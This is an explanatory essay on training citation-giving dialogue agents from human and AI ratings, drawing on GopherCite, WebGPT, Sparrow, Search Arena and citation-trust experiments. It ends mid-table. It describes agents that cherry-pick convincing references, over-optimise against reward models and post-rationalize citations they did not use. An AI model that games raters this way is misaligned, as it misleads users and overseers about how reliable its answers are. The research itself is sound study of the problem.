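# Rewarding plausible-looking evidence: does it train AI dialogue agents to persuade or to be accurate?

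## How dialogue agents are trained on ratings of evidence

A dialogue agent is a program that answers questions in conversation, and nearly all current ones run on a large language model. Many search the web and support their claims with a quotation or citation that the user can check. Developers train these agents partly on ratings. A judge decides which sample answers are good, and training makes similar answers more common. The judge may be another AI model, but in several of the systems that established the method it was a lay rater, someone with no special knowledge of the subject, who relied on the evidence on the screen. Such a rater can reward an answer because it is accurate, meaning correct about the world, or because the evidence beside it looks convincing. Accurate answers and convincing evidence often go together, and the question is what an agent learns from this training when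 they don't.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports two examples of the rater's task from work on GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. Raters had to say whether a quoted passage convinced them that the agent's answer was right, without opening any web page or looking anything up. In one example, the agent was asked at what angle the earth is tilted on its axis. It answered 23.4° and quoted a sentence from the Wikipedia article on axial tilt that gives the same figure, which plainly supports the answer. In the other, the agent was asked about the most famous building in Rennes. It answered Rennes Cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Roman Catholic church and a historic monument since 1906. Raters marked this answer as reasonable but unsupported, because the passage has no information on how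 famous the building is.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a similar agent at OpenAI, gives a practical reason for asking raters about support rather than truth. Many claims are too technical, subjective or vague for a rater to settle. Judging how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier, and raters agree with one another more often when they do it. But the paper also notes that this procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

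### From ratings to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. All later training is called post-training. For agents that cite evidence, post-training has usually begun with imitation. Developers collect good answers, either written by people or selected from a model's output, and train the model to produce similar ones. They then train it on ratings.

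The model answers the same question several times, and because it chooses its words partly at random, the answers differ. A rater reads two of them side by side and says which is better. People are too slow to rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use a few thousand or tens of thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would choose. It takes in a question and an answer with its evidence, and puts out a single number, *r*. Training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two answers, A and B, matches the chance that a rater prefers A:

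P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%. The formula doesn't include whether A or B is correct, so accuracy raises a score only to the extent that it influences the raters' choices.

Developers can use the reward model in two ways. With reinforcement learning they change the agent itself: it answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more probable, over many thousands of questions. Without a brake, the agent can collapse into repeating one kind of answer that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the training maximises

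r(question, answer) − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Nakano and colleagues used the penalty to limit over-optimisation as well, the condition in which an agent earns scores from the reward model that real raters would not give it.

The alternative to reinforcement learning is best-of-N selection, also known as reranking or rejection sampling. The agent samples N answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training of the agent, but it takes a lot of computation for each question. It can also work better. In WebGPT, raters preferred the best of 64 answers from an imitation-trained model to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58%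 for reinforcement learning against the same baseline. Both methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, so much depends on what the raters were looking at when they made their choices.

### GopherCite: the instructions and the raters

GopherCite is useful to examine in detail because Menick and colleagues published their full instructions to raters. They built the system from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent each question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to the model, which wrote a short answer followed by a page title and a quotation.

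The model had to quote its sources verbatim. As it generated a quotation, the software blocked any next word that would not continue a passage in the retrieved pages, and reinforcement learning penalized quotations that did not match their source. These measures made it very difficult for the model to invent quotations, but it could still choose which passage to quote, and the developers took no explicit steps against untrustworthy websites.

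Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation and the title of the page beside it, but without a web address. They judged each answer on two counts:

- **Plausible.** The answer has to work as a "reasonable reply to the question", as it might come up in conversation. An answer that is off-topic or incoherent fails.
- **Supported.** The quotation has to be enough to persuade the rater that "the whole answer is true", and not just a part of it. If the rater needs any further information to be convinced, the answer fails.

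An answer can be plausible but unsupported, like the Rennes Cathedral answer, or supported but not plausible. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that states this. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why.

Menick and colleagues also warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be deliberate lies. They told raters to use no outside tools such as Google and to assume, for the task, that Wikipedia is always correct. A rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported, however good the quotation. This was the only instruction that drew on the rater's own knowledge of the world, and it helps only with questions the rater could already have answered. After judging plausibility and support, raters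 gave an overall preference. They had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not. In all other cases they chose for themselves, with helpfulness, brevity and natural English as suggested grounds, and gave a reason in at least seven words.

The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform. They lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and held at least an undergraduate degree, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. In the first round, 100 of them rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. The 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time stayed, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113. Because the researchers' own ratings were the only standard, this filter selected people who applied the instructions as the researchers did. It did not test whether they could tell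 correct answers from incorrect ones when the quotation was misleading.

### GopherCite: the reward model and the results

The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. The researchers built 5,817 of these from FEVER instead of collecting them from lay raters. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia passages. Some of the constructed pairs set a claim against its denial, with the same quotation under both; others set a real quotation against a fake one made of random sentences. The fact-checkers' verdict determined which answer counted as better. When the researchers rated 50 of these pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time. These pairs did reward getting right whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim, though the standard was still a Wikipedia passage.

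The reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, learned from all these pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Its input was the question, the answer and the chosen quotation. Menick and colleagues left out the rest of the page so that the reward model had the same information as the rater. A quotation contradicted later in the same paragraph could therefore score as well as one that represents its page fairly.

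When answering a question, GopherCite went through the search results in turn and wrote each of its N candidate answers from a single page. The reward model then scored each candidate separately, so other pages could not count against an answer. If nine pages agreed and a tenth contradicted them in one clear, quotable sentence, the answer based on the tenth could still have been selected.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on two filtered sets of questions. The first had 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset whose questions mostly need short factual answers. The second had 121 from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", whose questions need explanations. At least three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided.

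| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions: plausible and supported | ELI5: plausible and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Imitation only, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of N | 75% (N = 64) | 67% (N = 16) |

The headline scores are 80% and 67%. Raters passed 83.5% of the Natural Questions answers and passages that human annotators had prepared. The margins of error are around six to eight points, which is too wide to rank the two best versions on Natural Questions but smaller than the gain from optimising against the reward model. Selection alone raised the share of the imitation-trained model's Natural Questions answers that raters passed from half to four-fifths.

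The reward model also helped the system decide when not to answer. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its best answer lowest, the share of its remaining answers that were plausible and supported rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

These percentages all come from raters' verdicts. They are good evidence that the training produced what raters were told to look for, but weaker evidence that the answers were accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, raters scored GopherCite's answers fairly highly even though most of them were untruthful.

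### What raters saw in WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

WebGPT's raters compared two answers that were longer than GopherCite's and quoted several references each. They rated the trustworthiness of the sources and marked how well the references supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to do independent research. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons with this detail but used only the overall verdicts in training, so a rater's doubts about a source affected training only if they changed which answer the rater preferred.

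For *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google gave crowdworkers a search tool to check the claims in the agent's draft replies. The crowdworkers rewrote the replies to fit what they found and added source URLs. The agent then learned by imitating these corrections and by ranking candidate replies, without reinforcement learning. In the evaluation, 73.2% of replies with claims about the outside world were attributable to known sources, and 65% carried a citation where one was required. This method let people look beyond the evidence the agent showed them, but it took much more work per answer.

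DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, brought GopherCite's method into longer conversations. Raters compared four possible replies, two of them accompanied by a short excerpt from a web page. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) told raters that "supported" meant "the evidence convinces you that the answer is correct". Raters judged 78% of the best version's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues add that such replies are not necessarily correct, because raters did no fact-checking. They also had GopherCite rated again on its 121 ELI5 questions, using the original procedure, and it scored 59%, compared with 67% the first time. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points and the two ranges overlap, so a difference of a few points between two such systems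 means little.

### Automatic rewards and AI judges

More recent work has automated much of the rating. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the rater with three automatic checks. The first compared each answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. The model gained a small reward for each fact it included and lost the same amount for each one it missed. The other two used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence and whether each citation contributed anything.

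*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards that tie citations more tightly to correctness. A statement that contains a known right answer earns 0.5. A citation that supports it earns another 0.5, and a bad citation loses 0.5. If the statement contains no right answer, its citation earns nothing, however persuasive it looks to a reader. A second stage of training also rewards the model for declining to answer when the retrieved documents do not contain the answer. Neither stage uses human raters. However, the method requires answers that are already known, which is feasible for quiz-like questions but much less so for the open questions people bring to a research assistant.

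For agents that write long research reports, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of specific criteria that a good report should meet. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, had one AI model collect documents on a topic and write both a research question and the criteria for answering it, and had a second AI model check the result. During training a further AI model acted as judge and scored each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The total reward was

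R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

Many of the criteria state facts from the collected documents, so the rubric rewards published content and is harder to satisfy with a single well-chosen quotation. The accuracy of that content depends on the documents and on the models that read them.

This kind of training still uses human judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) derives its rubrics from human choices between reports, but one AI model applies the rubrics during training and another, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges the finished agent.

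People can partly measure how well such judges work by reviewing their verdicts. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents on rubrics that take citations into account, human reviewers agreed with 95.1% of an AI judge's verdicts on 164 rubric items. That is a high rate for a well-defined task, but the sample covered only ten search runs. The runs also came from a model at the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning could reward it for answers that suit the judge.

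## Plausible, supported, accurate and truthful answers

GopherCite's raters passed an answer if it was plausible and supported, but a person who asks a question usually wants an accurate answer. An answer is plausible if it fits the question and supported if its evidence convinces a rater, whereas its accuracy depends only on the facts.

"Truthful" applies to an agent, and depends on both what it asserts and what it declines to assert. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. An agent can do this by answering correctly, expressing uncertainty or refusing to answer, so one that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The paper therefore also scores whether answers are informative. Its standard of truth is literal, so a statement that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly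 personalities", counts as false.

GopherCite's answers show that an answer can have some of these properties and lack others. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Raters marked this plausible and supported, though it is false. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire that is home to a rugby league team, it correctly answered Castleford. Raters marked this unsupported because the quotation names the team but doesn't mention the river or the county. Asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it gave a date in March 1977. A date is a plausible reply, but the quoted verse doesn't contain one, and the rugby match the poem celebrates took place in October 1972.

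An accurate answer can also come with a supporting source that the model did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model may already have learned in training that the answer is Berlin, and then cite a retrieved page that confirms it. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had taken the answer from the page.

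### GopherCite on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out false answers that a model could learn by imitating human writing. They tested many of the questions on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions.

Menick and colleagues had people make the usual judgment of whether GopherCite's answers to these questions were plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative. The answers came from the imitation-trained version of GopherCite, with the best of 16 selected. For comparison, raters also judged the truthfulness of answers from Gopher, the underlying language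 model, which was prompted but supplied no evidence.

| System | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted, without evidence | not rated | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but 22.4% of its answers were truthful. At least 36.9% of its answers were therefore plausible and supported but not truthful, which is more than three-fifths of the plausible and supported answers. The proportion would be lower on ordinary questions, since Lin and colleagues chose theirs to produce errors.

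GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher because it gave fewer safe non-answers. Menick and colleagues had trained it always to answer directly, and only 0.2% of its answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with about 10% of Gopher's. On these questions, supplying evidence and selecting for it produced many answers that looked well founded to raters, but hardly raised the share that were both truthful and informative.

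GopherCite made a similar mistake to the Red Bull answer when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, whose main character is a fireman with that job. Raters passed this answer too, although their comments suggest that they could see the claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues think that more attention to such cases would reduce the problem. Arguably, though, someone who asks what Red Bull gives you is asking about the slogan, in which case the raters understood the question better than the benchmark's writers did.

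Even with clearer instructions, a true answer may have no source to quote. Menick and colleagues point out that if the search finds no page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the agent can hardly support a true answer with evidence. The slogan "Red Bull gives you wings", however, is easy to find. The method works better when someone has written down the correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that we use only ten percent.

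Some true claims are hard to support with a quotation for other reasons. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, an agent would have to check every president's occupations. The number of Wikipedia articles that contain a certain word can be worked out from the whole encyclopedia, but probably no article states it. Training that rewards only answers with a short supporting quotation puts such claims at a disadvantage against false ones that somebody has published.

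### How genuine evidence misleads

A real quotation can still mislead, and whether a rater could notice this from the quotation alone depends on how it misleads.

The rating task was best suited to catching claims that the cited source does not support. Raters can compare the answer with the quotation, which is how they caught the missing date in the poem. They did not always catch such errors. GopherCite answered that people seek out Swiss watches because they cover the entire price range. Its quotation confirmed the price range but did not give it as the reason for the watches' popularity, and raters still marked the answer supported. If an agent provides only a link or a paraphrase, raters have to open the source to make the comparison.

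Readers can sometimes tell from a source's title or wording that it is unreliable. When asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, GopherCite answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska". The passage it quoted begins "Our sockeye salmon", which suggests a seller describing its own fish. Raters still accepted the answer as one about sockeye in general, although sockeye is also caught off Canada and Russia. An isolated error in a respectable source comes with no such clue. Menick and colleagues note that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list of approved sources would cover every claim of interest.

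Anyone who knows *Fahrenheit 451* can tell from the title that a quotation comes from a novel, but most quotations taken out of context are harder to detect. For example, if a page describes a popular belief and calls it a myth in the next sentence, a quotation that stops before that sentence looks sound.

When an agent cherry-picks a study, the quotation may represent its source fairly, but the rater's screen doesn't show that other studies failed to replicate the result. The same problem arises when an agent presents one side of a dispute as settled fact. A rater who already knew about the failed replications or the dispute could object, but a lay rater probably wouldn't know. Menick and colleagues suggest that a second agent could search for evidence against the answer, though they expect this to help only partly with contested claims.

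When a model adds a citation after forming its answer, the citation misrepresents how the model arrived at that answer. Even a rater who reads the entire source may find nothing wrong, because the source is real and may fully support the answer.

### Attribution and faithfulness

Researchers use separate terms for how a citation relates to its source and how it relates to the model's actual reasons. The relation to the source is called attribution. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement attributable to a source if a typical listener would agree that the statement holds according to that source. In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the passage, although the listener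 has to do the arithmetic.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave it to other tests to judge whether the statement is factual and whether the source is good. Attribution is therefore a weaker standard than GopherCite's "supported", which requires the rater to be convinced that the answer is true. For example, a listener can agree with the statement "According to its advertising, Red Bull gives you wings" without believing that Red Bull gives you wings.

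The second relation is faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it retained from training and then finds a document that seems to fit. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee faithfulness in GopherCite. The model wrote its answer before the quotation, but it already had the page in its input, so this order doesn't show that the quotation was an afterthought.

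Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was random.

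Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same claim. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The two tests differ too much in models and scoring to show why these rates are lower than the 57%.

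The results also have a more innocent interpretation, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The model had instructions to answer from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer.

The same study offers evidence on whether rewarding accuracy would also improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and the test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. However, the agents were given fixed passages and might behave differently when they can search for themselves.

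Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct method, replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. A model that repeated the false fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

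These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. In some of these answers, the model may therefore have used the passage but rejected an obvious error. The largest Qwen model did this openly in about a quarter of cases, giving both the date in the passage and the one in its memory and stating that the source looked wrong.

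Abbas and colleagues also ran automatic checkers that estimate whether a passage supports a claim. The checkers did no better than chance at identifying which claims the model had made from memory, even though the passages no longer contained the remembered date. A careful human reader could have noticed that mismatch, but not in ordinary use when the passage agrees with what the model remembers, as it may well do.

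Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required seven models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, and the models named the correct one at least two-thirds of the time. Replacing that authority with an unrelated one changed the verdict in 0% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The low figures are not all failures, because two different authorities can properly lead to the same verdict.

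For a reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany, an unfaithful citation of a reliable source works as well as a faithful one. Faithfulness matters more when the agent may be wrong. An agent that settles on an answer and then looks for a passage to fit it may find one even if the answer is false, so its citation is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns of an "illusion of verifiability" if models choose citations by shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

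### When persuasion is legitimate

Accurate evidence should convince people, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign when raters accept more answers. The concern is that answers may become more persuasive whether or not they are accurate. If half of an agent's answers are accurate, and raters accept 70% of the accurate ones and 30% of the inaccurate ones, then 70% of the accepted answers are accurate. If training raises acceptance of accurate answers to 90% and changes nothing else, that share rises to 75%, because the agent has become better at showing people what is true. If acceptance of inaccurate answers also rises by 20 points, to 50%, the share falls to 64%, although raters accept more answers overall in both cases.

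Some of what makes evidence convincing has little to do with whether it is correct. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have an AI model score how convincing a reference is from 1 to 5, based on qualities such as formal tone, objectivity, coherence and richness of evidence. These qualities are reasonable to want in a reference, but a false reference can have them all. The researchers hide the names in the reference so that the model cannot rely on its prior knowledge, and they measure the accuracy of the answer separately.

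Shen and colleagues also let a model cite its own memory, as long as it states how confident it is, and they check whether this confidence matches how often the remembered statements are correct. Such a citation gives a rater no outside evidence, but it would let an agent answer that Red Bull does not give anyone wings without first finding a page that says so.

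## What human and AI raters reward in a cited answer

If raters approved only of accurate answers, training on their approval could do little harm. The concern about such training therefore assumes that people, and the AI models that often rate answers in their place, approve of some answers for reasons other than accuracy. Researchers can test this assumption, and citations are a good test case because a rater can see that an answer has them without knowing whether they support it.

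### Votes in Search Arena

Search Arena is a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in March 2025. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous AI models with web search answered it side by side, and the visitor could vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected over seven weeks. The researchers treat a vote as a sign of which answer the visitor liked, not of which was correct. Three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

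To find out what won votes, the researchers extended the formula that developers use to train reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

Here s_A and s_B are the overall scores of the two models, each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, put on a common scale, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Answers won more often when they were longer (β = 0.334) and when they cited more sources (β = 0.209).

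The researchers then tested whether the quality of the citations mattered. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of question and downloaded more than 20,000 cited web pages. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke each answer into claims, matched each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. People checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in either kind raises an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

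This evidence for the premise is only a correlation, though it looks strong. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues do not report adjusting these coefficients for length. If visitors preferred answers with more claims, both coefficients would be positive even if nobody looked at the citations. The "irrelevant" label also covered some citations that a casual reader could easily mistake for support, such as pages on a related topic or sources that the claim went slightly beyond. The null result for contradicting citations may only mean that there were too few of them to measure an effect. Still, the votes show no clear penalty for citations that fail to support their claims, so a reward model trained on these votes would be unlikely to learn one.

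Some preferences for particular sources have a reasonable explanation. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, while those that cited technology sites, blogs and social media did slightly better. The researchers read the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when the visitor wanted recent news.

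A preference for citations would matter less if answers with more citations were usually more accurate. Search Arena doesn't measure accuracy, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) does, for chatbots answering questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its responses, and ranked third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. A comparison of a handful of models can't show whether citations predict accuracy among a single model's answers, which is what matters when a rater chooses between two samples from the same agent.

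### Researchers and AI judges

Specialists showed a different pattern in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two collections of choices between cited answers to scientific questions. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, covering 23 models. ResearchQA supplied only 169, all between the same two models, by annotators who had a PhD or worked at that level. The judges in both collections had access to the cited sources.

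The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same source give 0. The statistical model estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant, including length and how much content one answer has that the other lacks. For SciArena it also allows for differences between the models that wrote the answers and between types of question.

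The researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. On SciArena, an advantage of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects were larger on ResearchQA, at +11.7 and −6.5 points, but the margins of error are wide because there were so few comparisons. The ResearchQA annotators also sensibly marked answers down by 10.1 points per standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list, such as a citation number with no entry in the list.

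Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four AI judges, without the sources. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning on SciArena changes when it leads the other answer by one standard deviation on a given feature.

| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
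|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | no clear effect | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | no clear effect | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | no clear effect | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | no clear effect | +9.2 |

All four AI judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, but their other preferences varied widely. If these associations are causal, an agent trained against Skywork would be rewarded for citing less, and one trained against Gemma would be rewarded for writing more. The human annotators on ResearchQA also favoured longer answers, by 21.4 points, about twice the largest effect for any AI judge. None of the AI judges clearly shared the annotators' objection to mismatched references.

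Those results are correlations too, but the same paper includes an experiment. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles made every AI judge less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. A wrong address is arguably the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim, but the judges could not open the links and had to go by how the references looked. They also penalized wrong years in the past more than years in the future, although a future date is plainly a mistake.

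### Why the two sets of votes differ

Search Arena's visitors seem to like citations even when they are irrelevant, while the scientific annotators seem to want fewer. The obvious explanation is that researchers are more likely to recognize a padded reference list. Access to the sources could also matter, but most of the pages cited in Search Arena were publicly available, and neither analysis includes data on whether raters opened them. The questions also differ. Only a fifth of Search Arena's questions asked for a simple fact, and many asked for recommendations, advice or creative writing. The effect of citing more sources was strongest for questions that called for analysis and was not significant for practical guidance.

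Part of the contrast may come from the measurements. Search Arena's coefficient of 0.209 is for the number of cited sources, and adding a new source usually makes an answer more diverse by Hou and colleagues' measure. When they hold diversity constant, an answer with more citations mostly cites the same sources repeatedly. Both groups may therefore like answers that draw on several sources, and the researchers may merely dislike repetition. This would not explain why irrelevant citations did as well as supporting ones in Search Arena, because Hou and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims.

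Neither dataset is enough to separate these explanations. That would require giving the same answers to lay raters and specialists, with and without the sources, and also scoring the answers for accuracy.

### Do citations raise trust, and do people check them?

An experiment can rule out the effect of answer length by changing only the citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had written to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, and others saw the same text without them. The links significantly raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them. Since the text was the same, greater accuracy cannot explain the increase.

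Li and Aral also report that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, but their test of this was limited. In seven of the nine tasks, the "invalid" version had just one broken or invented reference among genuine ones. In the other two, both versions were the same because Google's original references were already faulty. The experiment shows that people overlook one bad reference, but not that they would trust a list made up entirely of bad ones. The effect of links also varied by subject and was significant for three of the nine questions.

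In the same experiment, some participants saw answers with coloured highlighting that marked which statements other web pages seemed to support or contradict. They trusted these answers less than plain text, even when the highlighting marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. That may be the right response to learning that parts of an answer are disputed, but if raters react the same way, an agent that states its uncertainty will score lower than one that hides it.

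In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant search results as citations, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust nearly as much as five.

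Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their figures do not quite establish this. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 higher than no citations. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, which would probably be larger if the analysis had allowed for each person giving ten ratings. The 0.27 drop is also hard to explain, because citations appeared only as numbers and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. In the rest, random and relevant citations looked identical, and the researchers found no drop in trust on later questions after someone had checked a citation. Some of the gap is therefore likely to reflect chance differences between the groups. The safer conclusion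 is that a citation raises trust a little when nobody looks at where it leads.

Most people don't look at the sources cited in an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1% of visits to a results page with an AI-written summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine AI systems and asked them to assess whether the answers were accurate. Even so, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. They were mostly very satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to give precise rates, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

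These were ordinary users, not paid raters. GopherCite's raters were shown the quotation and had to judge it, so they must have given it more attention than a web user gives a numbered link. The findings therefore apply more directly to agents that learn from users' votes or give their evidence only as links than to GopherCite.

### When an AI model argues for the answer

An answer can also come with an argument, which gives a judge more to think about than a link does. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments written by GPT-4o change people's minds about common-sense questions, which lay raters can judge without outside evidence. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and its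 argument against was that many people share theirs.

The researchers took 100 such questions from two benchmarks, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used the accepted answer and one wrong answer for each question. People rated how likely each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

| What raters saw | Social IQA: right answer | Social IQA: wrong answer | CommonsenseQA: right answer | CommonsenseQA: wrong answer |
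|---|---|---|---|---|
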